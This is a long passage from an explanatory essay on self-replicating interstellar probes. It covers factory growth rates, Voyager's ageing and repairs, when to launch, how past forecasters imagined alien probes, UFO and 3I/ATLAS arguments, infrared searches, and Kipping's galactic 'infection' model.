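Once a factory can copy itself, its growth depends on how long each copy takes. The lunar seed would need a year to set up and another year to make its own mass in new parts. If each unit then builds its own replica, the number of units doubles every year, and after 18 years the factory makes about 13 million tonnes of goods a year. Freitas and Zachary also considered letting all the units work together on one replica at a time. With $N$ units, the next one then takes only $1/N$ of a year, and reaching $N$ units takes

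$$T = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}$$

years. New machines start work sooner, so the factory grows by a factor of about 2.7 each year instead of 2. After 18 years it produces roughly 4 billion tonnes a year, which they compare to the industrial output of the whole world at the time.

This assumes that the work can be divided perfectly and that nothing has to come from Earth. At 96 per cent closure, a factory of that size would have needed about 150 million tonnes of "vitamins", the parts and materials it could not make itself.

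In the July exchange, the reader Randy Chung reasoned that because plants add 5 to 30 per cent to their dry mass each day, a factory might manage 1 per cent, which would double its mass in 70 days. He also suggested that the factory could start with crude tools and use them to make better ones, as early toolmakers did. Marinko replied that human toolmakers had a planet's worth of concentrated ores, water and air, and that a plant does not have to smelt its own parts from ore. He added that a factory with 99 per cent closure stops growing when its imports run out, however fast it doubles. At Chung's rate, the 100-tonne factory with 40 tonnes of vitamins would stop after just over a year. Starting with crude tools could still reduce the mass the probe has to bring, if the later tools can make the missing parts.

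AI forecasters have made similar estimates for the Earth. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, described three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they thought could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and with today's physical technology the robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year. In the last stage, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, a figure they based partly on how fast organisms reproduce.

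| Estimate | Time to double or copy | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas, interstellar factory | about 500 years | Factories and spacecraft of about 1980 |
| Freitas and Zachary, lunar seed | 1 year | Trial value for factories of about 1980 |
| Davidson and Hadshar, robot factories | about 1 year | Today's factories, run by AI |
| Chung, factory on an asteroid | 70 days | Plants, slowed down |
| Davidson and Hadshar, very small machines | days or weeks | Organisms and past rates of improvement |

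The estimate of one year for robot factories is easiest to check, because industry on Earth can already make all its own buildings and machines. In a rich country, these are worth roughly three years of output. If all output went into making more of them, and 5 per cent wore out each year, the stock would double in about two and a half years. Doubling in one year would require each machine to produce a little more than twice as much. Robots might achieve this because they could work day and night and would not need houses or shops.

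Construction time is a larger obstacle. A factory produces nothing until it is finished. If construction takes $\tau$ years and the total is to double every year, finished factories must produce

$$b = 0.69 \times 2^{\tau}$$

times their own value annually. With a construction time of one year, $b$ is about 1.4, but with three years, which is typical of a large chip factory, it is 5.5. An AI could shorten construction with better planning, but concrete still has to set, and new mines often take more than a decade to open. Some of that delay comes from permits rather than engineering.

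In *AI as Normal Technology*, published two months before Davidson and Hadshar's article, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued more generally that people and institutions limit how fast new technology spreads. They therefore expected powerful AI to change the economy over decades. This is a strong objection to yearly doubling in a country with courts, neighbours and safety rules. It hardly applies to a factory on an uninhabited asteroid, though such a factory would have no suppliers to provide missing parts.

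The difference between these estimates affects how fast probes spread across the galaxy less than one might expect. In Barlow's formula, probes that travel at a tenth of the speed of light in hops of ten light years spend a century on each flight. Increasing the building time at each stop from one year to 500 years therefore slows the frontier only by a factor of about six.

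## Ageing in transit and the case for launching later

Estimates of how fast probes would spread assume that each one still works when it arrives. The longest test so far is the flight of NASA's two Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977 to study the outer planets. Voyager 1 is still in contact after 49 years, but it has travelled only one light-day. At 17 kilometres per second, it would take about 77,000 years to cover the distance to Alpha Centauri. A forecaster who starts from Voyager has to ask how a machine could last that long, and why anyone would send such a slow probe when a later one could overtake it.

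### What has gone wrong on the Voyagers

The Voyagers are running out of power. Their generators turn the heat of decaying plutonium into electricity, and Popular Science's *NASA successfully gives Voyager 2 another year of life* (2026) puts the supply at launch at about 470 watts. Half of this plutonium decays in 88 years, which by itself would now reduce each craft's power by about 2.5 watts a year. NASA puts the actual loss at about 4 watts a year, because the parts that convert the heat are wearing out too. Engineers have gradually switched off instruments, and Voyager 1 has two of its original ten still running. In 2026 they also replaced three devices on each craft with ones that use less power, and had to swap all three at once to keep the craft warm enough to work.

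Old spare parts have worked surprisingly well. Space Daily's *The engineers trying to save a fading Voyager had one chance* (2026) reports that Voyager 1 fired a set of thrusters that had been idle for 37 years. In October 2024, a command to turn on a heater triggered the craft's automatic fault protection, which shut down the main transmitter. The craft switched to a much weaker transmitter that, according to Live Science's *Voyager 1 loses contact with NASA, turns on retro transmitter*, had not been used since 1981. Some parts in constant use have also far outlasted their tests. One instrument's motor, which NASA tested for 500,000 steps, made more than 8.5 million.

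Computer faults have been harder to deal with. In November 2023 a failed chip corrupted about 3 per cent of the memory in the computer that prepares Voyager 1's data. According to Space Daily's *In late 2023, Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data from interstellar space* (2026), engineers moved the affected code to undamaged memory and received readable data again on 20 April 2024. In October 2026 the craft fell silent for 48 hours. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* reports that one group of thrusters had gone offline and that the backups had taken over automatically. The data stopped again on 14 November, though a radio signal still arrives. Tangermann's *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (2026) reports that NASA was still looking for the cause on 27 November.

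People on Earth diagnosed the memory fault and wrote the repair. A probe several light years away would have to do both itself. An on-board AI would avoid the two-day wait that Voyager's engineers have for the result of each test, but the fault might be in the computer that runs the AI.

### Slow damage and what might prevent it

Marinko, the metallurgist who doubted that probes could replicate, also doubted that they would still work on arrival. Marinko assumed a voyage of tens of thousands of years. In that time, radiation knocks atoms out of place and turns some into other elements, which can make materials brittle. Metal under load slowly stretches, or creeps. Atoms diffuse through solder joints and thin films, and tin and zinc coatings grow fine whiskers that can cause short circuits. In a vacuum, some materials give off gas, and clean metal surfaces that touch can weld together.

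Marinko said there are essentially no data on machines older than about 50 years. This is fair for spacecraft, but a few machines on Earth have run much longer. An electric bell in Oxford has been ringing almost continuously since 1840 on its original batteries. However, it is far simpler than a computer, and it is famous only because it lasted, so it isn't a representative example. It is much easier to make an object last if it has no working parts. NASA expects the gold-plated records on the Voyagers to last more than a billion years, according to AP's *NASA's Voyager 1 phones home from an awe-inspiring one light-day away*.

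The Voyagers' survival is only weak evidence for or against a craft lasting 10,000 years. Between them, they have flown for about 98 years without a final failure. If the risk of such a failure is the same every year, the formula for testing self-driving cars, $n \approx 3/p$, gives 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below about 3 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, a craft would last 33 years on average and have almost no chance of lasting 10,000. But the Voyagers' record is also consistent with a risk of one in a million a year, at which 99 per cent of craft would last 10,000 years. The risk could also rise with age, and a different design would have a different risk.

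Nobody designed the Voyagers to last for millennia. Their plutonium would be useless after 10,000 years, or 114 half-lives, but this limits only probes that depend on plutonium. Uranium hardly decays in that time, so a probe could carry a reactor and start it near its destination.

Dormancy has a good basis in physics. For creep and diffusion, atoms have to jump over an energy barrier $E$, and the rate of these jumps falls steeply with the temperature $T$:

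$$\text{rate} \propto e^{-E/kT}$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. If the barrier is half an electronvolt, which is fairly low, cooling a part from 300 to 200 kelvin slows the process by a factor of about 16,000. Ten thousand years in the cold would then do as much damage as eight months at room temperature. A probe with its power off would become much colder than 200 kelvin between the stars without any refrigeration. Living things also show that a complicated system can survive a long dormancy. In 2005 Israeli researchers grew a date palm from a seed about 2,000 years old.

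Cold can also damage a probe, however. Materials shrink by different amounts, which can crack the joints between them, and pure tin can crumble to powder. Voyager's idle thrusters and transmitter are only partial evidence that hardware can survive dormancy, because heaters kept the craft warm. Cold also does not stop cosmic rays. Even at 20 rad a year, roughly the Curiosity rover's reading, a probe would receive 200,000 rad in 10,000 years, 13 times the highest dose in Google's chip test. Some hardened chips are rated for that total, but whether they would last for millennia is untested.

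Tolley, the reader who proposed a factory ship, suggested embedding probes in ice to protect them from radiation, a well-understood form of shielding. The Earth's atmosphere, which stops most cosmic radiation, has the same mass per square metre as ten metres of water. A small probe at the centre of a ball of ice five metres in radius would have nearly half as much shielding in every direction, but the ice would weigh 480 tonnes. Accelerating that much ice to high speed would take a great deal of energy. A slow probe would need less energy, and it also needs the protection more.

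Redundancy has helped keep the Voyagers working, but spare parts alone are not enough for the longest flights. Suppose a computer has an even chance of lasting 50 years and the risk of failure stays constant. Its chance of lasting 200 years is one in 16, so a probe with 50 such computers has a 96 per cent chance that at least one still works. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years is one in $2^{200}$, and no possible number of spares would make up for that. If keeping the computers dormant reduced the risk a hundredfold, 10,000 years of dormancy would carry the same risk as 100 years of operation, and ten computers would give a 94 per cent chance that at least one still works. This assumes the computers fail independently, but identical parts of the same age often wear out together.

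Self-repair has the least evidence. Spacecraft can switch to spare parts and accept new software, but none has made itself a replacement part in deep space. Marinko objects that the repair systems age too. Machines that could repair one another might still outlast any of their parts, as living tissue does, but they would need nearly full closure and would have no asteroid to mine for raw material on the way.

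### How long to wait before launching

A probe needs to last 10,000 years only if its builders launch it at a speed that makes the trip that long. If later probes will be faster, waiting may get one there sooner. Let $D$ be the distance, $t$ the delay before launch and $v(t)$ the speed available by then. The probe arrives after a total time of

$$T(t) = t + \frac{D}{v(t)}$$

Suppose speed grows exponentially at a rate $g$ from a starting value $v_0$, so that $v = v_0 e^{gt}$. Each year of delay then adds a year of waiting and takes about $gD/v$ years off the trip. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it takes off more than it adds, so the best time to launch comes when

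$$v = gD, \qquad t = \frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{gD}{v_0}$$

The trip then takes $D/v = 1/g$ years, whatever the distance. For a star 10 light years away, a starting speed of 0.001c and growth of 2 per cent a year, the results are:

| Years before launch | Speed | Years in flight | Years until arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001c | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 0.007c | 1,353 | 1,453 |
| 200 | 0.055c | 183 | 383 |
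| 265 | 0.2c | 50 | 315 |
| 300 | 0.40c | 25 | 325 |

The builders don't need to choose the launch date precisely. Launching 50 years too early delays arrival by 36 years, and launching 50 years too late delays it by 18. The starting speed also has a modest effect, with a value ten times lower adding 115 years. The growth rate matters more, since a rate of 1 per cent a year moves the earliest arrival from 315 years to about 560.

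For a star 100 light years away, the formula gives a speed of 2c, which is impossible. Waiting therefore stops helping once probes approach the speed of light. If speeds kept growing at 2 per cent a year, they would almost reach that limit after about 345 years, and the trip would still take 100 years.

Andrew Kennedy published the wait calculation in 2006. He assumed that speeds would keep growing exponentially and called the temptation to keep postponing a launch the incentive trap. He calculated that if the economy grew by 1.4 per cent a year, the earliest a probe could reach Barnard's Star, about six light years away, was about 1,110 years after 2007. The formula above gives nearly the same answer if probes start at Voyager's speed and their speed grows half as fast as the economy. Speed would grow at that rate if the probes' energy grew with the economy, because energy rises with the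 square of speed. Kennedy found that the best launch date comes long before probes approach the speed of light, as Heller (2017) reports in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*.

Heller extended the calculation to speeds near that of light, where exponential growth has to stop. He also found that record speeds grew by about 4.7 per cent a year from steam locomotives to Voyager 1, much faster than Kennedy had assumed. At that rate, there is no point in waiting for a faster probe once one can reach its target in about 20 years.

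These results make ageing a smaller problem for nearby targets. With growth of 2 per cent, the best trip takes 50 years, about as long as the Voyagers have flown. With Heller's growth rate, it takes less than half as long. Marinko's figure of tens of thousands of years is based on a current limit on speed, which the senders might overcome before they launch. A direct flight across the galaxy would still take tens of thousands of years at any speed, though self-replicating probes could cross it in short hops.

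### Which probe arrives first

Graeme Smith, an astronomer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, studied which of a civilisation's probes would reach another civilisation first. Centauri Dreams' *The Order of Interstellar Arrival* (2023) describes his study, in which the senders launch one generation of probes after another, starting with something like Voyager. The receivers can explore their own planetary system but cannot reach other stars. Smith found that the farther away the senders are, the more likely it is that one of their advanced probes arrives before the early ones.

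This follows from the wait calculation. If speed grows exponentially, the first probe to arrive has speed $v = gD$, so doubling the distance doubles its speed. Smith also considered speeds that grow by the same amount $a$ each year. Minimising $T$ then gives a speed of about $\sqrt{aD}$, which still rises with distance, but more slowly. In the 10-light-year example, a probe launched at the start has covered only 3 per cent of the distance when the one launched 265 years later arrives.

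In Smith's model, later probes overtake early ones such as Voyager, so an alien probe that reached us would probably belong to a later generation than an improved Voyager. Smith adds that its technology might be too advanced for the receivers to reverse-engineer. However, his model predicts the probe's speed, and the rest of its technology need not advance at the same rate.

Smith's conclusion depends on the senders continuing to improve their probes. If they die out, lose interest or reach a top speed early, their old probes may be the first to arrive, or the only ones. Some probes may also reach other stars without being aimed at them. According to HeadTopics' *Voyager 1 Becomes First Spacecraft to Reach One Light-Day from Earth*, Voyager 1 will pass within about 1.7 light years of the star Gliese 445 in roughly 40,000 years, long after its power has run out.

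### When waiting is a mistake

Growth in speed can easily stall, as it has since Voyager. At 4.7 per cent growth a year, a craft leaving the solar system today should be about eight times as fast as Voyager 1, but none has left faster. The Parker Solar Probe has reached about 190 kilometres per second, which roughly fits Heller's trend, but it did so by falling towards the Sun and cannot use that speed to leave. Builders who delay a launch to wait for faster craft lose those years if the progress never comes.

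The formula also leaves out the part of progress that comes from launching things, because it treats progress as something that happens while everybody waits. A reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out that a slow probe sends back data along the way that would help the designers of a faster one. A civilisation can send cheap probes early and better ones later.

Senders may also care about more than the arrival date. Those who doubt that their civilisation will last another 265 years have a reason to launch now, and those in no hurry may prefer a slow probe because it needs less energy. The wait calculation gives the best policy for arriving as early as possible, so it predicts behaviour only if the senders share that goal.

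AI could make probe speeds grow faster. Suppose that AI research raised the growth rate from 2 to 10 per cent a year and that the best available design, perhaps a laser sail, could not exceed 0.2c. Builders would reach that speed after 53 years instead of 265, and a probe could arrive at the star 10 light years away after 103 years instead of 315. If AI found the best design within a few years, there would be almost no reason to wait after that. Until then, faster progress would strengthen the case for waiting, because a probe launched today would become outdated sooner.

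Testing how long a probe lasts would still take time. To show that it will last 50 years, engineers can heat its parts to speed up creep and diffusion, which follow the same exponential law that makes dormancy attractive. But heat does not reproduce the damage done by cosmic rays or deep cold, and it can cause failures that would never happen in flight. The builders would have to test for radiation and cold damage separately, or accept the risk and launch several probes.

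## Predicting a probe's size, visibility and behaviour

A probe that survives a flight between stars might be as small as a bacterium or as large as a factory, and it might hide, announce itself or ignore anyone it finds. Nobody has observed such a probe, so forecasters have to rely on physics and on the example of humans, the only technological species we know of. For more than a century, they have tended to imagine aliens using the newest human machines of the time.

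### Mirrors, canals, airships and radio

In 1869 the French poet and inventor Charles Cros proposed signalling to Mars or Venus with electric lamps and large curved mirrors. The flashes would stand for numbers, which would build up a picture point by point, much as weavers already coded their patterns. Cros hoped any inhabitants would flash a reply.

The Suez Canal opened in 1869, and from 1894 the American astronomer Percival Lowell mapped hundreds of straight lines on Mars. He argued that its inhabitants had dug canals to bring water from the polar ice to a drying planet. In 1907 the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace replied that only madmen would send scarce water through open channels across such a desert. This was a good objection to open canals, but it didn't rule out covered pipes. The lines themselves did not exist. In 1903 the astronomer Walter Maunder had asked schoolboys to copy,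 from a distance, a picture of Mars without canals, and many of them joined its faint spots into lines. In 1965 the Mariner 4 spacecraft photographed craters and no canals.

In November 1896 people in Sacramento, California, reported a bright light travelling through the night sky. By the following spring, newspapers across the Midwest were describing cigar-shaped airships with propellers and searchlights, much like what the public expected engineers to build next. Small powered airships had flown since 1852, but none could have made these journeys. Although one Texan report of a crash described a pilot from Mars, most papers credited a secret inventor.

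In 1899, when radio was only a few years old, the inventor Nikola Tesla picked up regular groups of clicks on a receiver in Colorado. He later wrote that he might have been the first to hear a greeting from one planet to another. Nobody knows what he heard, but suggestions include natural radio noise and Guglielmo Marconi's early tests.

The historian of science Charbonneau (2024) traces the same habit through the modern search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*. Frank Drake made the first radio search in 1960, just as spacecraft were filling nearby space with artificial radio signals. At a US–Soviet conference in 1971, during the arms race, the astronomer James Elliot suggested exploding both countries' nuclear arsenals far from Earth. This would disarm both countries and produce X-rays that other civilisations might detect.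 More recently, astronomers worried about the Earth's climate have planned to look for industrial pollutants in the air of distant planets, and many SETI scientists now expect that any aliens they find will be AIs. Charbonneau concludes that we know nothing about alien intelligence and project our own anxieties onto it.

This history explains why an idea occurred to people when it did, but not whether the idea is right. Radio became fashionable in SETI because people had just built large radio telescopes, but radio waves also travel at the speed of light and pass easily through interstellar dust, whoever sends them. There is also an argument for expecting AI. The astronomer Seth Shostak argues that humans developed AI so soon after radio that any species we hear from has probably done the same. Its weakness is that it generalises from one species.

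The anthropologist Denning found in *Ten Thousand Revolutions* (2006) that SETI scientists tend to generalise from single cases in human history, where anthropologists would compare many cultures. One estimate she discusses used humanity's record of wars, population growth and democracy to conclude that technological civilisations last at least 150 to 200 years. She asks why Earth years should be the right unit for a species that might live much longer or shorter lives than ours.

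One of Denning's older examples is the Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens, who in 1698 took dark spots on Jupiter to be clouds of water and from them inferred rain, plants, animals, reasoning creatures, and finally houses and farms. Even if each of those six steps had an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance of all six being right would be only 26 per cent. She also disputes the common assumption that intelligence leads to advanced technology. Our species existed for tens of thousands of years before elaborate, durable tools became widespread, and many societies later did well with very few of them.

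The historian George Basalla blamed such mistakes on scientists who discuss culture without understanding it. Denning is more generous and thinks bold guesses are legitimate in SETI because a successful search would eventually test them. This defence works only for guesses that some observation could test.

### Microscopic watchers and visible craft

The dispute over whether any unidentified flying objects (UFOs) could be alien probes is a useful case for checking how people reason about probes, because participants mix claims about what a visitor could do with claims about what it would want. Physics can limit only the first kind of claim. None of the arguments in the dispute is evidence that such probes exist, and NASA and the US defence office that investigates the reports have found no evidence of extraterrestrial technology.

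The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reasons mainly from what an advanced civilisation could build. According to *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Why UFOs are not Aliens* (2023), he bet $150,000 against $1,000 that no past sighting would turn out within five years to have a "worldview-shattering origin". Those odds make sense only for someone who puts the probability below about 0.7 per cent. He argues that known physics allows surveillance by robots a thousandth of a millimetre across, built with stronger bonds than those that hold a bacterium's proteins in shape, so a visitor would not need large craft. This argument sets a lower bound on what an advanced civilisation could do, as Drexler recommends.

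Magnus Vinding, a philosopher, replied that some kinds of surveillance, computing or manoeuvring might benefit from size. For imaging, he is right. A lens of width $D$ cannot separate details closer together than an angle of about

$$\theta = 1.22\,\frac{\lambda}{D}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light. For a device one micron wide, this angle is about 35 degrees, so at a distance of one metre it could not make out anything smaller than about 60 centimetres. Seeing a centimetre-sized object from an orbit 400 kilometres up takes a telescope about 24 metres wide. Sending the results to another star would also take a large transmitter.

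Tiny devices could work together and get close to what they observe. The telescope and transmitter could stay in space, where people would be much less likely to notice them. A single micron-sized robot could not do everything Yudkowsky suggests, but a swarm with a distant relay station might. The physics of imaging does not require a large craft near an airport.

Whether a visitor would avoid being seen depends on its motives. Yudkowsky argues that aliens who wanted to hide would succeed, aliens who wanted to help openly would have cured cancer, and aliens who wanted neither would have taken the Solar System apart for its matter and energy. Vinding objects that this leaves out mixed motives. Visitors might usually hide but sometimes show themselves, to test our reactions or to get us used to them, as researchers do with wild apes. They might also leave the Solar System intact to avoid attracting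 the attention of other civilisations. These examples show that Yudkowsky's list is incomplete, but not that any of the additional motives is likely.

The economist Robin Hanson developed a mixed motive in detail. His essay *UFOs* supposes that life from one planet seeded the cluster of stars in which the Sun formed. In this story, a civilisation around one of these sibling stars arose millions of years before ours and banned large visible changes to the universe. It wants us to obey the ban willingly, so it tries to gain the highest status among us by giving us brief, impressive glimpses of its craft. It never talks to us, because we would probably hate some of its answers to our questions. Hanson claimed only that the story isn't crazy, not that it is true. According to Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan says that Hanson doubts that aliens are visiting, and the two have bet on it. Hanson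 paid $10, and Caplan will pay him $10,000 plus interest if he is ever convinced that aliens have visited in their lifetimes.

Hanson divided his story into four steps and gave each at least a 10 per cent chance, which comes to at least one in 10,000 before considering any sightings. Readers objected most to the last step, that visitors who were here would behave like the reported UFOs. Hanson answered that human societies often do things that are hard to explain, so nobody should be confident about what aliens would do. One reader replied that this uncertainty is a reason to give any particular behaviour a very low probability, because a huge number are possible.

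The reader has the better argument. Yudkowsky can't rule out occasional visibility without knowing the motives involved, but that ignorance doesn't justify giving a complicated plan a 10 per cent chance. Forecasters can more safely predict behaviour that would serve many different goals, such as collecting information or energy.

In his reply to Yudkowsky, Vinding also argued that our existence rules out visitors who would have consumed the Solar System. If most visitors would have done so, those who hide imperfectly make up a larger share of the remaining possibilities. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that visitors have come, and that 99 per cent of visitors would consume the system, 0.9 per cent would hide perfectly and 0.1 per cent would occasionally show themselves. Our existence raises the last group's share of possible visitors from 0.1 to 10 per cent, but it also lowers the chance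 that there are any visitors from 50 to about 1 per cent. The probability of occasionally visible visitors therefore rises only from 0.05 to 0.1 per cent.

In *From AI to distant probes* (2024), Vinding imagines our descendants sending AI-driven probes to other stars, partly to learn how life develops and partly to stop rising civilisations from becoming rivals. The inhabitants hardly ever see these probes and cannot understand them. Vinding gives this future a probability of perhaps 1 to 10 per cent. He then reasons that if one civilisation studies a thousand others at about our stage, we have only a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the observer rather than one of the observed. He therefore argues that we should consider it more likely that probes are watching us than that we will one day send such probes.

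The ratio is correct if we have no other information about which civilisation we are, but it doesn't fit his estimate. If we had a 1 per cent chance of becoming the observer, then with a thousand observed civilisations our chance of being observed would have to be 1,000 per cent. To keep the ratio, the first probability must be below 0.1 per cent. Someone who accepts the swap can therefore become more doubtful about our future probes instead of more confident about alien ones. The argument does show that anyone who finds the first story sensible and the second ridiculous is being inconsistent.

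### The energy of stopping

Samir Varma, a physicist who spent three decades in finance, looked for a physical objection to visiting probes, partly in response to the economist Tyler Cowen, who puts the probability that some sightings are alien drones at about 10 per cent. In *You Can't Quietly Park at 0.1c*, Varma calculates that a 100-kilogram craft at a tenth of the speed of light carries about $4.5 \times 10^{16}$ joules, roughly the energy of ten megatons of TNT. If it brakes evenly over ten years, it must shed energy at an average of 140 megawatts and travels half a light year before stopping.

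Sunlight pushes a perfect mirror at the Earth's distance with about nine millionths of a newton per square metre. Varma concludes that stopping the craft would take a sail of around a square kilometre, and notes that sunlight is weaker farther out, where most of the braking would have to happen. Including that effect makes the problem far worse. If the pressure is $p_0$ at the Earth's distance $r_0$ and falls with the square of the distance, the most energy that sunlight can remove from a sail of area $A$ on its way in to $r_0$ is

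$$E = \int_{r_0}^{\infty} p_0 A \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^2 dr = p_0 A r_0$$

or about 1.4 megajoules per square metre. The sail would need an area of some 33,000 square kilometres, and it would have to weigh nothing. Even a sheet of carbon one atom thick would carry about 250 times more energy than sunlight could remove from it. Varma cites a design by René Heller and Michael Hippke for stopping a probe at the star Proxima Centauri. It has a ten-gram payload on a 76-gram sail hundreds of metres across, and it can arrive at no more than 4.6 per cent of the speed of light.

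A magnetic sail could brake against interstellar gas, but Varma argues that this also needs a large structure or a long distance. He concludes that a fast probe would either fly past in hours or arrive with an enormous braking system, and that neither resembles a small craft hovering over a city.

The energy figures are sound, but they don't show that a probe would be conspicuous. A 140-megawatt source half a light year away would be thousands of times too faint for any existing telescope. The probe could also fold up or discard its sail before it neared the Earth. Physics limits how a craft can stop, but one that stopped long ago could look like almost anything. Varma accepts that a probe might have parked in the asteroid belt millions of years ago, but would expect it to leave detectable traces.

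Slower probes avoid most of the difficulty, because at one per cent of the speed of light the same craft has a hundredth of the energy. Varma then asks where the factories are, since self-replicating probes that had been spreading for millions of years should have left processed asteroids and waste heat. This objection is reasonable against probes that build a great deal, as Barlow's would. It is much weaker against a single probe that observes without copying itself, and we cannot work out from physics which kind the senders would choose.

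Finally, Varma estimates the probability that the sightings are probes. He gives three features a 1 per cent chance each if the objects were probes: their small size, their lingering in plain view and the ambiguity of the evidence. Multiplying these by a 5 per cent prior gives one in 20 million. He calls the numbers illustrative, and two of them are guesses about motive. A reader complained that he had left out how likely the same reports would be without any probes. With prior $p$, and with $L_1$ and $L_0$ as the probabilities of the reports with and without probes as their cause, Bayes' theorem gives

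$$P = \frac{p L_1}{p L_1 + (1-p) L_0}$$

If ordinary causes such as balloons and camera faults were almost certain to produce such reports, $L_0$ is close to 1 and Varma's result is about right. If $L_0$ were 1 per cent, the result would be a hundred times higher, about five in a million. Including ordinary causes would then strengthen the case for probes, though not by enough to matter, whereas Varma says it can only weaken the case.

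His calculation also uses a prior for alien probes existing anywhere in the Solar System, while its other factors concern whether probes caused these sightings. A hidden probe in the asteroid belt would not affect reports from airports. The calculation is therefore a fair argument against attributing the sightings to probes, but it provides hardly any evidence about a probe that nobody has seen.

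### The nickel in 3I/ATLAS

In July 2025 a survey telescope in Chile discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third known interstellar object to pass through the Solar System. The Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb suggested that it might be a piece of technology, though he thought a natural comet much more likely. In August, observers at the Very Large Telescope reported nickel vapour around the object but no iron. The two metals normally occur together, and Loeb noted that nickel without iron is found in industrially produced alloys. One way to refine nickel is to combine it with carbon monoxide to form a gas, nickel carbonyl. Ellery would use the same chemistry in his self-copying factory.

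Loeb's comparison rests on one shared feature, which can have a natural cause. Comets contain carbon monoxide too. If nickel carbonyl forms in a comet's ice, it should evaporate at a lower temperature than the equivalent iron compound, so a comet far from the Sun would release nickel first. Astronomers had already found nickel vapour around ordinary comets and around 2I/Borisov, an earlier interstellar comet.

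The natural explanation also predicted that iron would appear as the object warmed up, whereas a comparison with industrial alloys gives no reason to expect this. Later spectra showed iron once 3I/ATLAS came within about 2.6 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. The extremely high ratio of nickel to iron then fell towards the values for ordinary comets. Nobody has directly detected the carbonyls, so their role is still uncertain.

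Other observations of 3I/ATLAS also fitted a comet. The James Webb Space Telescope found that the gas around it was rich in carbon dioxide, with some water and carbon monoxide. In December 2025 the Breakthrough Listen project searched for radio signals from it with the Green Bank Telescope and found no artificial ones. This result alone does not rule out a probe, which might send nothing or use a narrow beam pointed elsewhere.

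### Searching for heat

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a search that does not require guessing what machines aliens build. He reasoned that a civilisation whose energy use kept growing would eventually capture most of its star's light. Whatever it used the energy for, it would have to get rid of nearly all of it again as heat. If the collectors surround a star of power $L$ at a distance $R$ and radiate outwards as a black surface, their temperature is

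$$T = \left(\frac{L}{4\pi R^2 \sigma}\right)^{1/4}$$

where $\sigma$ is the constant from the radiator calculation. Around a star like the Sun, at twice the Earth's distance, this gives about 280 kelvin. The star would look dim in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared, at wavelengths of about ten thousandths of a millimetre.

Thermodynamics requires any large user of energy, biological or artificial, to give off waste heat. Dyson also assumed that a civilisation would want, and capture, a good part of a star's output. Even then, it might escape notice by beaming its waste heat in one direction or radiating it from a much larger and colder surface.

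In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues published a search of about 100,000 galaxies that NASA's WISE satellite had observed in the infrared. They found none in which more than 85 per cent of the starlight came out as waste heat. In 2024 another team checked about five million stars in our own galaxy and picked out seven with unexplained infrared light. Radio observations have since suggested that dusty background galaxies explain the infrared light from at least some of the seven.

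Such searches cannot find a single probe. The computer in Hein's 260-tonne design gives off 100 megawatts of heat, about as much as an asteroid 800 metres across in the middle of the asteroid belt. The belt has more than a million objects at least that large. A close look might show that the probe was warmer than a rock at that distance. With Carlsmith's estimate of the computing needed, the probe would give off as much heat as a boulder two and a half metres across.

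### A model without a machine

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, models an "infection" that starts in one galaxy and spreads to others, without specifying its mechanism. The infection could consist of self-replicating probes or of something nobody has thought of, as long as it keeps spreading and prevents observers like us from arising in the places it reaches. Kipping warns that assumptions about advanced behaviour "often age poorly", and gives the Martian canals as an example.

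The model has three inputs: the rate $\lambda$ at which each galaxy starts an infection, the speed $u$ at which infections spread, and the date from which they can start. If the universe were not expanding, the infected fraction after a time $T$, with $n$ galaxies per unit of volume, would be

$$f = 1 - \exp\left(-\lambda T - \frac{\pi}{3}\, n \lambda u^3 T^4\right)$$

The first term in the exponent covers infections that start in the galaxy itself, and the second covers those that arrive from elsewhere. An infection that began a time $s$ ago fills a sphere of radius $us$, and adding up the volumes of these spheres over all starting times gives the factor of $T^4$.

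Kipping's full calculation includes the expansion of the universe. For the starting date, he notes that rocky planets existed by about 2.8 billion years after the Big Bang and that the Earth took 4.5 billion years to produce a technological species. Adding the two gives a cautious date of 7.3 billion years. He considers 4.5 billion years more realistic, because some planets probably formed earlier and evolution may sometimes be faster. Half the universe is infected by now in each of these cases:

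| Earliest start after the Big Bang | Speed | Galaxies that have started an infection |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3 billion years | 0.1c | 1 in 240,000 |
| 4.5 billion years | 0.1c | 1 in a million |
| 4.5 billion years | close to c | 1 in a billion |

For the middle case, the simple formula gives about one in 350,000. The full result is lower because galaxies used to be closer together and so easier to reach. Filling 99.9 per cent of the universe takes only ten times as many infections as filling half of it, so only a narrow range of spawn rates leaves it partly filled.

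Kipping takes this as a sharp limit on how often aggressive expansion begins. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) includes a reader's objection that the idea of such probes extrapolates from our current technology. That applies more to Hart and Tipler's version than to Kipping's, which doesn't specify a type of machine. Another reader pointed out that the model can't be used to show whether anyone could build a device that survives the journey and keeps copying itself. This is true, but if no one could build one, the spawn rate would be zero, which is compatible with Kipping's limit.

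The model still assumes that infections spread at a constant speed and never stop, retreat or leave a habitable region alone. Its most important assumption is that infected galaxies no longer produce observers. Without it, our existence would be no evidence about whether our galaxy is infected. Probes that arrived and only watched, as in Vinding's story, would not count as an infection.

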